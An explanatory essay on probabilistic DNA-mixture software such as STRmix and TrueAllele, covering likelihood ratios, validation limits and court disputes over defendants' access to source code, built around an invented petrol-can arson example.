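The analyst's most important choice is usually the number of contributors, which nobody knows for certain in a real case. Forensic Biology Section analysts are told to choose the smallest number that explains the data. Assuming too many contributors increases the risk of including somebody who left no DNA, and assuming too few increases the risk of excluding somebody who did. The choice mostly affects the ratio for the person who left the least DNA, who would be Harker on the petrol can.

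Analysts also decide which peaks are artefacts, which loci to leave out and what the alternative hypothesis should be. They may assume that a particular person contributed. If a colleague of Harker's owned the can, for example, the analyst could include the colleague under both hypotheses, which makes it easier to work out the other person's genotype.

Analysts must also judge whether to trust a run. The New York City medical examiner's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Software Operating Instructions* (2026) tells them to look more closely if a statistic that compares separate sampling chains exceeds 1.2, because the chains may not have settled on the same answer. Analysts must also check that the result of comparing a person with the mixture fits their "qualitative expectations". If it does not, they can consider running the program again assuming one more or one fewer contributor.

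Rechecking surprising results is a sensible way to catch a wrongly prepared file, but analysts may not recheck a wrong result that they expected. North Carolina reduces this risk by requiring analysts to interpret the crime sample before they compare it with a suspect. TrueAllele does not use the suspect's profile when it infers the genotypes, though its operators still choose the number of contributors.

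Some of the rules favour the defendant. North Carolina calculates the ratio for three population groups and reports the lowest, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. It treats any ratio between 1/1,000 and 1,000 as uninformative and reports no number.

### How far people can inspect the model

Harker's lawyer could hire a statistician to go through the petrol can result locus by locus. STRmix reports the weights it gave to the genotypes, so the statistician could ask whether the peaks justify 70% for 9,12. The model's quantities, such as the amount of DNA each person left, also correspond to things outside the program, unlike the numbers in the gait network.

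Other scientists have written their own programs from published equations. *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* presents one whose code anyone can read. Programs that model the peaks differently can disagree about the same mixture, but experts can look for the assumption that caused the difference. Publishing the equations does not prove that a company's code implements them correctly, so defendants ask for the source code.

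Some laboratories use a less transparent method to estimate the number of contributors. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, for example, has trained machine-learning models to do this. One drawback, according to Gill and colleagues, is that it may be unclear how such a model reached its estimate. Researchers have added a separate tool to help users understand it.

### From a ratio to a probability

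To get the probability that Harker's DNA is on the can, Bayes' rule combines the likelihood ratio with how probable that was before the test:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the swab was poor and the ratio was only 10,000. If the other evidence shows that the second contributor was one of the 400 employees, each equally likely, the odds before the test are 1 to 399. Multiplying by 10,000 gives odds of about 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If the contributor could instead have been any of a million people living nearby, the same laboratory result raises the odds from 1 to 999,999 to about 1 to 100, or a probability of only 1%. As with the cold hit, about 100 other people in a population that large should match too.

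A ratio of 10,000 means that the peaks are 10,000 times more probable if Harker contributed than if he did not. This is different from the probability that he contributed, given the peaks. With a million possible contributors, a ratio of 10,000 still leaves a 99% chance that the DNA is *not* his. It is therefore a mistake to read the ratio as a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is innocent. Statisticians call this mistake transposing the conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy. Specialists make it too, and *GITAD 2020*, a review of a testing programme for forensic laboratories, lists it among the three main mistakes in the programme's written exercises.

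The wording of testimony can encourage this mistake. Bove correctly explains the ratio as how many times more likely the mixture was if the defendant contributed than if not. He then quotes the government's expert, who said that a match was that many times "more probable than a coincidental match". A juror could easily think this compares the chance of guilt with the chance of a coincidence. The confusion matters less with a ratio of 1.5 trillion, because even with a million possible contributors, the odds that the DNA is Harker's are about 1.5 million to 1.

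### Why very large ratios are persuasive

If the model is correct, the chance that an unrelated person who did not contribute to the mixture gets a ratio of x or more is at most 1/x. This limit is mathematical, so it covers ratios in the trillions, even though nobody could test a program on a trillion innocent people to see how often it wrongly gives one of them such a ratio.

The table shows why. Out of 100 typical people who never touched the can, four have the genotype 9,12 and a ratio of 22.6. One has 9,9 and a ratio of 6.5, and one has 9,15 and a ratio of 3.2. The other 94 have a ratio of zero. Before rounding, these ratios add up to 100, so the average is 1.

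This is true in general. To find the average ratio for non-contributors, take each possible result O, multiply its ratio by its probability when H₂ is true, and add up the products:

Σ Pr(O | H₂) × [Pr(O | H₁) ÷ Pr(O | H₂)] = Σ Pr(O | H₁) = 1

The two H₂ terms cancel, and the probabilities of all possible results under H₁ add up to 1. (If some results are possible only under H₁, the average is below 1, which makes the limit stricter.) *A Good check on the Bayes factor* credits this theorem to Alan Turing.

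The limit holds because a ratio is never negative. If more than 1 in 1,000 non-contributors had ratios of at least 1,000, those people alone would bring the average above 1. In the table, the limit for a ratio of 22.6 is 4.4% of non-contributors, and the actual figure is 4%. For a ratio of 1.5 trillion, the limit is one unrelated person in 1.5 trillion, which is far more people than are alive.

*Declaration of Mark W. Perlin (US v. Mills)*, a statement for a murder case, argues from this limit that a very large ratio may not need a separately reported error rate. This is a good argument against a coincidental match between strangers if the model is right, but it does not cover every way a reported match can be wrong.

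### What the limit leaves out

The model may not suit the sample. Before STRmix, the police laboratory in Victoria, Australia, used a program called DNAmix, which assumed that no alleles had dropped out. The laboratory realised that this assumption was wrong for the samples it was analysing and had to redo the calculations in a number of cases. Gill and colleagues report that one ratio fell from 550 billion to 3, and that the state's police chief ordered all DNA evidence kept out of court. Under the original model, at most one stranger in 550 billion would have been expected to score so high.

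Close relatives of a real contributor are more likely than strangers to match by chance, because they share much of his DNA. *Assessing Adventitious Matches of Non-Donors Related to True Contributors* reports simulations in which the software correctly excluded most siblings, parents and children of contributors, but gave some relatives ratios of a million or more. If the defence suggests that Harker's brother handled the can, the analyst should calculate a ratio with the brother as the alternative, which STRmix can do.

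Even a correct ratio only concerns whose DNA is in the sample. Harker may have left DNA on the can by moving it at work a week before the fire. Gill and colleagues warn that treating the ratio as if it measured how the DNA got there, or which body fluid it came from, can lead to miscarriages of justice.

Mistakes in handling the samples can matter more than any of this. A British laboratory once accidentally reused plates that had held earlier samples, and police wrongly arrested a man named Adam Scott. If a technician puts Harker's reference sample into the tube for the petrol can, the program may correctly calculate a very large ratio for DNA that was never on the can, and its output may show no sign of the mistake.

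Suppose that sample mix-ups produce a false match like this for 1 innocent person in 10,000. The jury then needs to know how much the laboratory's *report* of a ratio of 1.5 trillion should count, given that the report could be the result of a mix-up:

- If Harker's DNA is on the can, suppose the probability of such a report is close to 1.
- If it is not, the probability is about 1/10,000 for a mix-up, plus at most 1/1.5 trillion for a coincidence.

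The second part of that sum is negligible, so the report multiplies the odds that the DNA is Harker's by about 1 ÷ (1/10,000), or 10,000. That figure would barely change if the program had calculated a quadrillion. If the contributor was one of the 400 employees, the probability that the DNA is Harker's is about 96%. If he could have been any of a million people, and nothing else pointed to Harker, it is about 1%.

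The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and many mix-ups would produce no match or hide a real one rather than implicate an innocent person. Perlin and colleagues cite an error rate of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, when two people manually review easy samples containing one person's DNA. That rate is for reading the results, not mixing up tubes, but it is still far higher than one in a trillion.

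A better statistical model would not fix this. Laboratories can look for contamination by comparing their results with the DNA of their staff and with other samples they have processed, and they can repeat the test. If a second laboratory took a new swab from the can and a new sample from Harker, and each laboratory independently made this kind of mistake 1 time in 10,000, the chance that both would falsely implicate him this way would be 1 in 100 million. But if a police officer had got Harker's DNA on the can before either laboratory received it, both would probably find it there.

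## What validation tests can and cannot establish

The limit of one stranger in 1.5 trillion on Harker's DNA result assumes that the program models mixtures correctly. Laboratories test that assumption by running the program on mixtures whose contributors they know.

A technician mixes volunteers' DNA in known proportions, such as 80% from one person and 20% from another. The mixture goes through the same machines as a crime sample, and the program compares it with the profiles of contributors and non-contributors. A likelihood ratio above 1 for a non-contributor is a false positive, and a ratio below 1 for a contributor is a false negative. Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022), in *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, ran more than 2,600 analyses to test another such program on over 280 mixtures of two to five people's DNA.

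A count of false positives alone can mislead, because even a perfect program will produce some. In the invented example of the petrol can, 4% of strangers shared Harker's genotype at one locus and so got the same ratio as he did, 22.6. A ratio of 3 for a stranger is an ordinary coincidence, but a ratio of 3 million, in a test of a few thousand people, probably means something has gone wrong. A useful study therefore sorts its errors by the size of the ratio.

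### The figure of 0.005%

In the appeal that Bove decided, the government relied partly on a false positive rate of 0.005% for TrueAllele. The figure comes from the 2014 study of 92 samples from 72 real Virginia cases, so nobody knew for certain who had contributed to the samples. Perlin and colleagues made 111 comparisons between the genotypes TrueAllele had inferred and the profiles of known people, and reported 101 matches.

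To estimate false positives, the researchers simulated 10,000 people from each of three population groups, drawing alleles at random according to how common they are. They compared all 30,000 with each of the 101 matching genotypes. Of the 3.03 million comparisons, 133 (0.0044%) gave a ratio above 1. Of those, 100 were below 10, and only one was above 1,000, at roughly 6,000.

This is good evidence that unrelated people seldom match by chance when the program has determined a genotype precisely. It is not much evidence about other errors, because the people compared were invented and so had no brothers whose DNA could be in the mixture and no samples that could be put in the wrong tube. The study also left out the ten comparisons in which TrueAllele had found no match. If the genotypes in those were less certain, strangers would have matched them more often, so the reported rate may be a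 little too low.

The study also could not count false negatives directly. Perlin and colleagues treated the 101 matches as correct because false ones were so rare. To check accuracy, they showed that the logarithms of the ratios were spread evenly over their range, as they expected for such a varied set of samples. This is a weak check, because if a program squared every ratio, turning a million into a trillion, the logarithms would still be spread evenly, but over a wider range.

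The 0.005% error rate covers every likelihood ratio above 1, but the ratio in Bove's case was 11.5 trillion. The government's expert estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion for a ratio that large, a rate nobody has observed. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) explain in *Commentary on: Thompson WC* that TrueAllele calculates error rates from a distribution of likelihood ratios that the program itself constructs. The estimate therefore depends on the model that validation is supposed to test.

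### What a run without errors can show

Suppose a program has a probability p of making an error on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean run would be surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

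When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent tests, all without error | Error rate the tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 438 trillion | 1 in 146 trillion |

Supporting a claim of one error in a million takes 3 million tests with no errors, or about 4.7 million if one error occurs. Supporting the claim in the last row would take more than 50,000 tests for every person alive.

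Real validation studies are far smaller. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026) cites one in which 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures. Even if each mixture counted as an independent test and none had gone wrong, the error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 940 under the rule.

The Virginia study limits errors that depend on the stranger's profile much more tightly than errors that depend on the mixture. None of its 3.03 million comparisons gave a stranger a ratio above 10,000, which by the rule of three puts the rate of such errors below about one in a million. But the comparisons were not fully independent, because they used the same 101 genotypes 30,000 times each. Since each stranger was new, this reuse matters mainly for errors that depend on the mixture, such as those caused by an unusual pattern of stutter or a wrong number of contributors. For these errors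 the study amounts to 92 tests, one per sample, so the rule of three only puts their rate below about 3%. If one mixture in 50 had a fault of this kind, there was about a 15% chance that none of the 92 samples would have it.

Tests at moderate ratios can support the model on which the 1/x limit depends. Trusting that model at a ratio of 11.5 trillion may well be reasonable, but it is an extrapolation, so "one in 146 trillion" is not a measurement.

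### What makes a likelihood ratio right

Counting false positives and negatives does not show whether a program's likelihood ratio is right, because ratios of 50 and 50 million both count as correct when the person did contribute to the sample. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that analysts assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that for any given sample "there is no single, true likelihood ratio". Two analysts can reach different ratios because they use different data, models or assumptions.

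Some ratios are still better than others, because a program can be well or badly calibrated. If it is well calibrated, a ratio of about 10 turns up ten times as often among contributors as among non-contributors. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 people of each kind, and 60 contributors get a ratio of about 10. About six non-contributors should get one too. If 30 do, the reported ratio of 10 is too high and should be 2.

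Two well-calibrated methods can still disagree about a particular case. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of April days can forecast a 30% chance every morning. Another, with satellite pictures, might forecast 90% on some mornings and 5% on others. Over many Aprils, both forecasts may match how often it rains, though the second is much more useful. Similarly, a program that uses less of the DNA data may properly give a ratio closer to 1.

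### Two programs and one plastic bag

In a federal drug case in California, STRmix and TrueAllele both analysed a faint DNA mixture from a plastic bag that had held drugs, and both results favoured the defendant. STRmix calculated that the data were 24 times more probable if he had not contributed to the mixture than if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. If the other evidence gave a 50% chance that his DNA was on the bag, STRmix's result would reduce that chance to 4%, and TrueAllele's would reduce it to less than one in a million.

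The prosecution, unusually, asked the judge to exclude the DNA evidence. The judge held a hearing but never ruled, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge and the defendant pleaded guilty to a lesser one.

William Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, compared the two results locus by locus in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023). He traced the gap to differences in modelling, in the estimated share of each contributor and in the threshold below which each program ignored a peak. He also blamed an "ad hoc" procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci, though Perlin, Butt and Wilson say the procedure rests on a validation study. Thompson concluded that such results depend on "a lattice of contestable assumptions", and that the programs need testing on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

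The replies from both companies' sides put most of the difference down to the input. Perlin, Butt and Wilson point out that TrueAllele used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24, because the laboratory's rules excluded peaks below 40 units from the STRmix analysis. They reran STRmix with other cut-offs:

| Lowest peak used | Number of peaks | How many times more probable the data are if he did not contribute |
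|---|---|---|
| 90 units | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 units (as in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 units | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 units | 54 | 4.8 million |

They conclude that more data gave more information. The last two rows don't quite support this, since adding 16 more peaks made the result weaker. Some of those peaks may have been noise, or may have been real and matched the defendant's profile.

STRmix's defenders also lowered the cut-off but drew a different conclusion. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, used 25 units and got a figure of about 125,000, much closer to TrueAllele's, but they do not take this as evidence that the lower cut-off is better. Laboratories choose a cut-off when they validate their instruments, and they set it high because counting a false peak usually does more harm than counting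 a faint real one does good. The letter quotes Berger's comparison with weather forecasting. If two forecasters disagree, we learn only that forecasts can differ. It helps to know that one was right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%.

The main dispute is over what analysts should do in future cases. Thompson wants analysts to repeat the calculation with several cut-offs and numbers of contributors, and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues object that this produces many ratios with no way to tell which is best, and makes it easy to choose a convenient one. When they assumed a third contributor, for whom they saw no evidence, and used a cut-off of 10 units, the ratio fell to 4.

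A fixed cut-off prevents shopping for a favorable result, but it also keeps the court from learning that a cut-off of 10 or 20 units would have made the STRmix result more than 100,000 times stronger. A laboratory could avoid both problems by choosing a range of settings in advance and running all of them before it looks at the suspect's profile. This would show how much the result depends on the setting, but not which ratio to believe. To learn that, someone has to make mixtures as faint as this one and see which settings produce misleading results least often. Thompson and his STRmix critics agree that this experiment needs known samples.

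In *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder case, STRmix and TrueAllele apparently gave conflicting results on whether the DNA pointed to the suspect. Kalafut and colleagues report that STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed to scrapings from the victim's fingernails. They also quote an email in which Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. They suspect that different cut-offs again explain the difference. In 2016 the trial judge excluded the STRmix result because the police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and he later acquitted Hillary.

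### Whether the tests cover this sample

A low average error rate can hide a high one for difficult samples. Suppose a laboratory runs 9,800 tests on plentiful DNA from two people and makes no errors. It runs another 200 on faint traces from handled objects, like the swab from the petrol can, and makes ten errors. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, but for samples like Harker's it is 5%.

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) asked American courts to separate the question of whether a forensic method works in general from whether it works as applied in the case at hand. Murphy (2024), in *Give Me Liberty or Give Me the Source Code*, cites PCAST's report for the view that DNA programs could not reliably interpret mixtures of more than three people. Developers have since published larger tests, including the 31-laboratory STRmix study, which responded to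 PCAST, and a TrueAllele study of mixtures with up to ten contributors.

PCAST added in 2017 that judges should ask whether the published studies "adequately address the nature of the sample being analyzed". Thompson (2023), in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin*, quotes the passage, which lists the quantity and quality of the DNA, the number of contributors and the suspect's share of the mixture. PCAST also rejected a claim it attributed to Perlin, that his software could not mathematically implicate the wrong person. Perlin denies making the claim, but John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, says he remembers the meeting as PCAST described it. Whoever is right, the invented stranger with a ratio of about 6,000 in the Virginia study is a counterexample to the claim.

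NIST published a draft of its own review in June 2021 and the final version in December 2024. In it, Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting DNA mixtures. They also warn against applying a general statement about reliability to a specific case, because too many variables affect the result. A court needs to know how the method performs on samples like the one in the case. It also matters which laboratory did the work, because laboratories have produced a wide range of results from the same mixtures.

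Courts have drawn different conclusions from the review. Bove recounts that in *United States v. Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge's error in admitting STRmix evidence without a hearing on its reliability was not harmless. The court relied largely on NIST's draft, which said that complex mixtures with little DNA lacked "established and accepted criteria" and that outsiders had too little public data to assess reliability. The final version kept only the second criticism. Bove was not persuaded by *Russell*, partly because the trial judge in his own case had held a full hearing. In his view, Daubert does not require the kind of external assessment NIST wanted, and peer review and general acceptance carried more weight.

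In March 2025 the federal trial judge in *United States v. Johnston*, in New York, looked much more closely at the particular sample and excluded DNA results from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a summary by defence lawyers Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, attributes the exclusion to gaps in what that laboratory could do and the government's failure to give it necessary facts about the case. In a December 2025 brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society*, the same lawyers argue that the analyst's hypotheses did not reflect how few people were likely to have touched the comforter. That matters because relatives of a real contributor match by chance more often than strangers do.

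Some of this evidence would have been excluded even with better validation. Nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on his own comforter, so the judge also excluded the results as irrelevant. The government wanted the jury to infer an assault from them, but a ratio about whose DNA is present cannot establish how it got there. The government has appealed to the Second Circuit.

### Who ran the tests

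Murphy complains that nobody independent of TrueAllele's developers has validated or peer reviewed it, and reports that trial courts in Maryland and Louisiana have excluded its results. The government in Bove's case listed 42 validation studies, eight of which had been peer reviewed. The government's expert had helped write seven of those eight. Bove answered that the reviewers were anonymous, independent scientists, and that the defence could raise the expert's authorship in cross-examination.

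His answer resolves the complaint about peer review but not the one about testing. Reviewers normally read a paper without mixing new samples or rerunning the program. They can object to a weak statistical test, but they cannot see samples that the authors tried and never mentioned. A developer has a financial reason to choose samples that suit the program, and can do so without intending to deceive. Developers also know how to get the best results from their own software, so a busy police laboratory may do worse with it.

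Outsiders may misuse a program when they test it. Kalafut and colleagues point to a 2021 paper in which Riman, Iyer and Vallone compared two programs and acknowledged that they had misused one of them. Iyer and Vallone also co-wrote NIST's review. Tests by the laboratories that use a program are a reasonable compromise, and the 31-laboratory study of STRmix pooled results from such tests. Its critics McNevin, Wright, Chaseling and Barash called the study a "valuable first step" and proposed further experiments, according to *Response to: Commentary on: Bright et al.* (2020).

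Publishing the data would help more than changing who writes the papers. If a laboratory released the peaks and the ratio from every test, including the failures, Harker's lawyer could pick out the samples that resemble the one from the petrol can and count the errors. Some laboratories offered to show NIST their validation studies in private. Butler and colleagues declined because the public would then have to trust NIST's authors instead of the laboratories.

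An outside body can also prepare the mixtures and withhold the answers until each laboratory has submitted a ratio, so that no laboratory can hide its failures. Collaborative Testing Services, which runs proficiency tests for forensic laboratories, began offering one for probabilistic genotyping in 2022.

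## Whether the defence needs the source code

An outside body that prepares the mixtures and withholds the answers still sees only a program's inputs and outputs, so Harker's lawyer may also want an expert to read the source code. Cybergenetics has published TrueAllele's equations but keeps the code a trade secret. American courts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether a defendant may see it.

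### The argument for access

The argument has four premises:

1. Code can depart from the published method. A programmer may mistype a formula, or add a rule for awkward samples that never gets into a paper.
2. Tests may miss the departure.
3. Somebody whom the state accuses on the strength of the output is entitled to look for it.
4. A protective order can guard the trade secret. This is a court order that lets an expert read the code but forbids them to disclose it or use it outside the case.

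Validation can miss a mistake that affects few samples. Suppose a mistake in a DNA analysis program's code matters only when three contributors share an allele and one peak is close to the cut-off, which happens in one sample in 2,000. A laboratory that validates the program on 300 mixtures has an 86% chance of never triggering the mistake. An expert who reads the code could find it without such a sample, because the faulty line is always there. But the expert could also miss it, since a line that fails only on unusual inputs can look reasonable.

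The third premise is more about fairness than probability. Cybergenetics may be right that its program works, but the prosecution has to prove its case, and a defendant doesn't have to take a company's word for part of it.

### The argument that testing is enough

In Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, Perlin compares reading code to reading a car's blueprints instead of driving it. "Lawyers read, scientists test," he says. On this view, running a program on known samples shows whether it gives good answers, whatever the code looks like. The published method also lets the defence criticise the science, or write its own version and compare the results.

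Opponents of access add that a general rate of coding errors proves nothing about a particular program. One defence expert has testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would have 600 errors, but some could be as minor as a misspelt menu label. A court cannot tell from the average whether any of them ever changed a likelihood ratio.

Asking a defendant to name a specific fault is reasonable when he wants the court to throw the result out, but not when he only wants to see the source code, because he needs the code to find the fault. Once his expert has examined the code properly and found nothing, it is fair to ask for something specific. Some of the disagreement between courts comes from applying the same demand at these two stages.

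Most courts have refused access to TrueAllele's code. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists 24 state cases. In 14, the court ultimately refused the defence access, most recently in Georgia in February 2026. In eight, the court addressed the code in a ruling on admissibility. Orders to produce the code stood in only two, and in one of those nobody had moved to quash the request.

### New York's FST

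The strongest support for the first two premises comes from a different program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The New York City medical examiner's office wrote this DNA software and kept its code secret. In 2016 a federal judge in Manhattan ordered the office to show the code to the defence. Nathan Adams, an engineer who reviews DNA evidence, found that under some conditions the program dropped a locus from its calculation, which the published description of the method did not mention. The office stood by its results.

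A laboratory had validated a program and used it in casework while the code contained a step that outsiders did not know about. This does not show how often the hidden step changed a result, or by how much. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021) reports that New York stopped relying on the software because its flaws were so significant. That may overstate the role of the flaws, because a laboratory can have other reasons to replace an in-house program with a commercial one.

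The protective order also kept other defendants facing FST results from reading the code until 2017, when the news organisation ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the order and published the code.

Even then, courts disagreed about FST. In *United States v. Jones* (2020), the federal appeals court for New York upheld a trial judge's decision to admit an FST result. It applied Daubert and asked only whether the judge had abused his discretion, which is hard for a defendant to show. In the same year, New York's highest court, which applies the Frye test, criticised judges for relying on validation that the medical examiner's office had done itself.

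New Jersey went further in *State v. Rochat* (2022). A jury had convicted Daniel Rochat over the murder of a woman whose killer set her on fire in her home. The medical examiner's office had used FST on a mixed DNA sample from a sink in a condominium he used. According to Midpage, Rochat argued that nobody else used the program and that its code contained serious errors. The appeals court reversed his convictions and ordered a new trial because the state had not clearly established that scientists generally accepted FST, or the office's technique for testing very small amounts of DNA. The court did not find that the ratio was wrong.

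### Access on terms in New Jersey

A year before *Rochat*, the same appeals court decided *State v. Pickett*. Prosecutors wanted to use a TrueAllele result against Corey Pickett and asked for a Frye hearing. According to a brief from Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert read the code and take only handwritten notes, but not run it. Pickett asked for full access under a protective order, and the trial judge refused.

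The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. The Cyberlaw Clinic, which had argued for this result, describes the test in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). A defendant facing novel DNA software can obtain its source code and development documents if he shows a "particularized need" for them. The trial judge must weigh whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, whether the court can safeguard the company's intellectual property, and anything else particular to the case. The appeals court found that Pickett had met the test.

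The court relied mainly on the first premise. Unless opponents scrutinise the code, the judges wrote, "no finding that it properly implements the underlying science could be realistically made" (quoted in Associated Press, 2021). The state's Attorney General had argued that access was unnecessary. The judges also discounted the many earlier refusals. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled Source Code Novel Probabilistic Genotyping* reports that they traced these refusals to a remark in a 2012 Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, which later courts had repeated without examining it, and that they called the result a "house of cards".

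The appeals court suggested that the protective order include penalties for a leak, such as professional discipline, suspension of a licence and criminal contempt. In March 2021 the trial judge issued the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*, which opens by citing the need to keep confidential material from being used outside the case. Software companies accept this arrangement when they sue each other over patents, though a company might reasonably fear a leak despite the penalties. The appeals court offered a patent court's model order as guidance.

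Some of the material before the court was unreliable. In a published reply, STRmix (2021) said that several briefs from outside groups had made incorrect statements about its program. One of the briefs was by the computer scientist Mats Heimdahl and a colleague. Heimdahl later admitted taking claims about recalculated DNA results from newspaper reports, and cross-examination in another case showed that the claims were inaccurate. The main argument still holds, because it depends only on the possibility of a fault, and FST had already provided an example.

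### What happened when experts got in

Three weeks after *Pickett*, a federal judge in Pittsburgh followed it in *United States v. Ellis*, refusing to quash a subpoena for TrueAllele's code and ordering the parties to draft a protective order (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021). Defence experts then read the code, though one wanted more access than he got. Ellis pleaded guilty, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

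That expert later testified for Hunter Anderson, the defendant in the appeal that Bove decided. He did not identify any error in TrueAllele from his time with the code, but the Ellis protective order still bound him, so his silence does not show that he found none. Bove points out that Anderson's lawyers could have asked for relief from the order and did not. That is a fair point against them, but it is only weak evidence that the code is sound.

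In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit reversed a federal trial judge who had excluded a STRmix result because of shortcomings in the testing. It held that a method is testable if somebody can assess its reliability, and that even serious deficiencies in the testing are normally matters for cross-examination. The dispute was more about the tests than the code, but the reasoning makes it harder for defendants to demand the source code, because if the chance to test a program satisfies Daubert, they have to explain why they also need to read it.

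### The gun swab in Anderson

Pennsylvania police searching a bedroom found a gun in a bag, along with two loaded magazines and Anderson's ID. Anderson, who was on parole, was in the room. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether any of it was his. It sent its data files to Cybergenetics, which reported that the DNA mixture was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to it than if another white person had.

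Anderson asked the trial judge to exclude the result. At a two-day hearing, Perlin's company had to defend a program whose code the defence could not read. The defence did receive:

- the algorithm, meaning the description of the calculations that the code carries out;
- the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the profiles from the gun and from Anderson;
- about 27,000 other DNA profiles from a university laboratory;
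- documents on the testing of the two main parts of the program, one of which separates the mixture while the other calculates the ratios;
- a log of changes to the code, including fixes for bugs;
- the results Cybergenetics got when it ran the same data through five unaffiliated programs.

The judge refused to order disclosure of the source code and admitted the result. In March 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed both decisions. Bove reasoned that the question under Daubert is whether anyone can test the method, and that the defence could have tested it. He considered the source code only the algorithm written in a programming language, and the defence already had the algorithm.

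That last point assumes that the programmers implemented the algorithm correctly, which is what the defence wanted to check. If they did, the code adds little, but if they made a mistake, a description of the algorithm will not show it. The change log helps more because it shows what kinds of mistakes the company has made before, but it lists only those somebody has found.

The chance to run the program was valuable. In the earlier example, a mistake that affects one sample in 2,000 would affect about 13 of 27,000, if those samples were typical. An expert who knew who had contributed to each sample and had time to run them all would very probably find the mistake. Bove mentions no results from any such tests by the defence.

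The five other programs are even better evidence. Bove records that each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. Different people wrote them, so a typing error in TrueAllele could hardly explain why all six agreed. The programs started from the same laboratory data, and they could all be wrong if Cybergenetics set each of them to assume the same wrong number of contributors, but TrueAllele's source code would not reveal that mistake either. For this swab, the comparison removes most of the worry about a hidden bug, although Cybergenetics ran it and the opinion does not give the five ratios.

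Bove also suggested that the defence could have compared its materials with the source code of those other programs, which was readily available. This is less convincing, because reading a competitor's code can show how to write such a program properly but not whether Cybergenetics did.

The defence answered the government's 42 validation studies by citing an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. Perlin conceded that an error affecting a ratio was "hypothetically possible" but said extensive testing had produced nothing like it. Bove called the defence's case speculation because it never connected the average to TrueAllele. He was right that the case was speculative as evidence that the ratio was wrong.

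#### Whose acceptance counts

Anderson's experts said that computer scientists and software engineers did not generally accept TrueAllele. Bove held that these were the wrong communities to consider. Earlier courts in his circuit had considered acceptance among specialists in forensic identification, or among forensic geneticists, and he saw no obvious limit if software engineers were included, since nearly every science uses software. The government had ample evidence of acceptance among DNA specialists. About 400 organisations had used TrueAllele over more than 25 years, as had over 250 criminal defence teams, and courts had admitted it in 37 American cases.

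The worry about where to stop is real. But while geneticists are best placed to judge the model of how peaks behave, few of them could say whether a million-line program, or even a much shorter one, carries out that model correctly. The defence had argued that TrueAllele should meet the software standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Bove took no position on whether it should, and held only that the lack of such standards was no legal ground for exclusion.

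#### What the ruling leaves open

*Anderson* is a ruling about admissibility. "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device," Bove wrote, and he pointed to the other rules that require prosecutors to hand over evidence. Those rules mostly cover what the prosecution has, and a private company held the code. The defence could instead seek a subpoena to the company, as in *Ellis*. Bove noted that his court had never reviewed the *Ellis* order, and he did not overrule it, so a trial judge in the same circuit could presumably still grant a similar one. A defendant who seeks one will need a more specific reason than Anderson gave. Other courts have also refused access, including New York's highest court in *People v. Wakefield*.

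Bove left several of the defence's complaints for cross-examination at trial, including the dispute over whether the company had followed industry standards. But Anderson pleaded guilty to possessing the gun, on terms that let him appeal the DNA ruling, and received 78 months in prison, so no jury heard the figure of 11.5 trillion or any criticism of it. *Ellis* also ended in a plea. Cross-examination does little to protect defendants who decide they cannot risk a trial once a judge has admitted such a number.

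### A case in which the defence read the code

Paul Caneiro's lawyers did get the source code for STRmix, the software used to analyse DNA in the investigation into the killing of his brother, his sister-in-law and their two children in Colts Neck, New Jersey, in November 2018. Two laboratories had analysed the DNA with two versions of the software. Its developers had never filed a trade-secret claim, according to Forensic Magazine, but the code reviews still took place under protective orders. One version was reviewed over three days in November 2022 and the other in May 2024.

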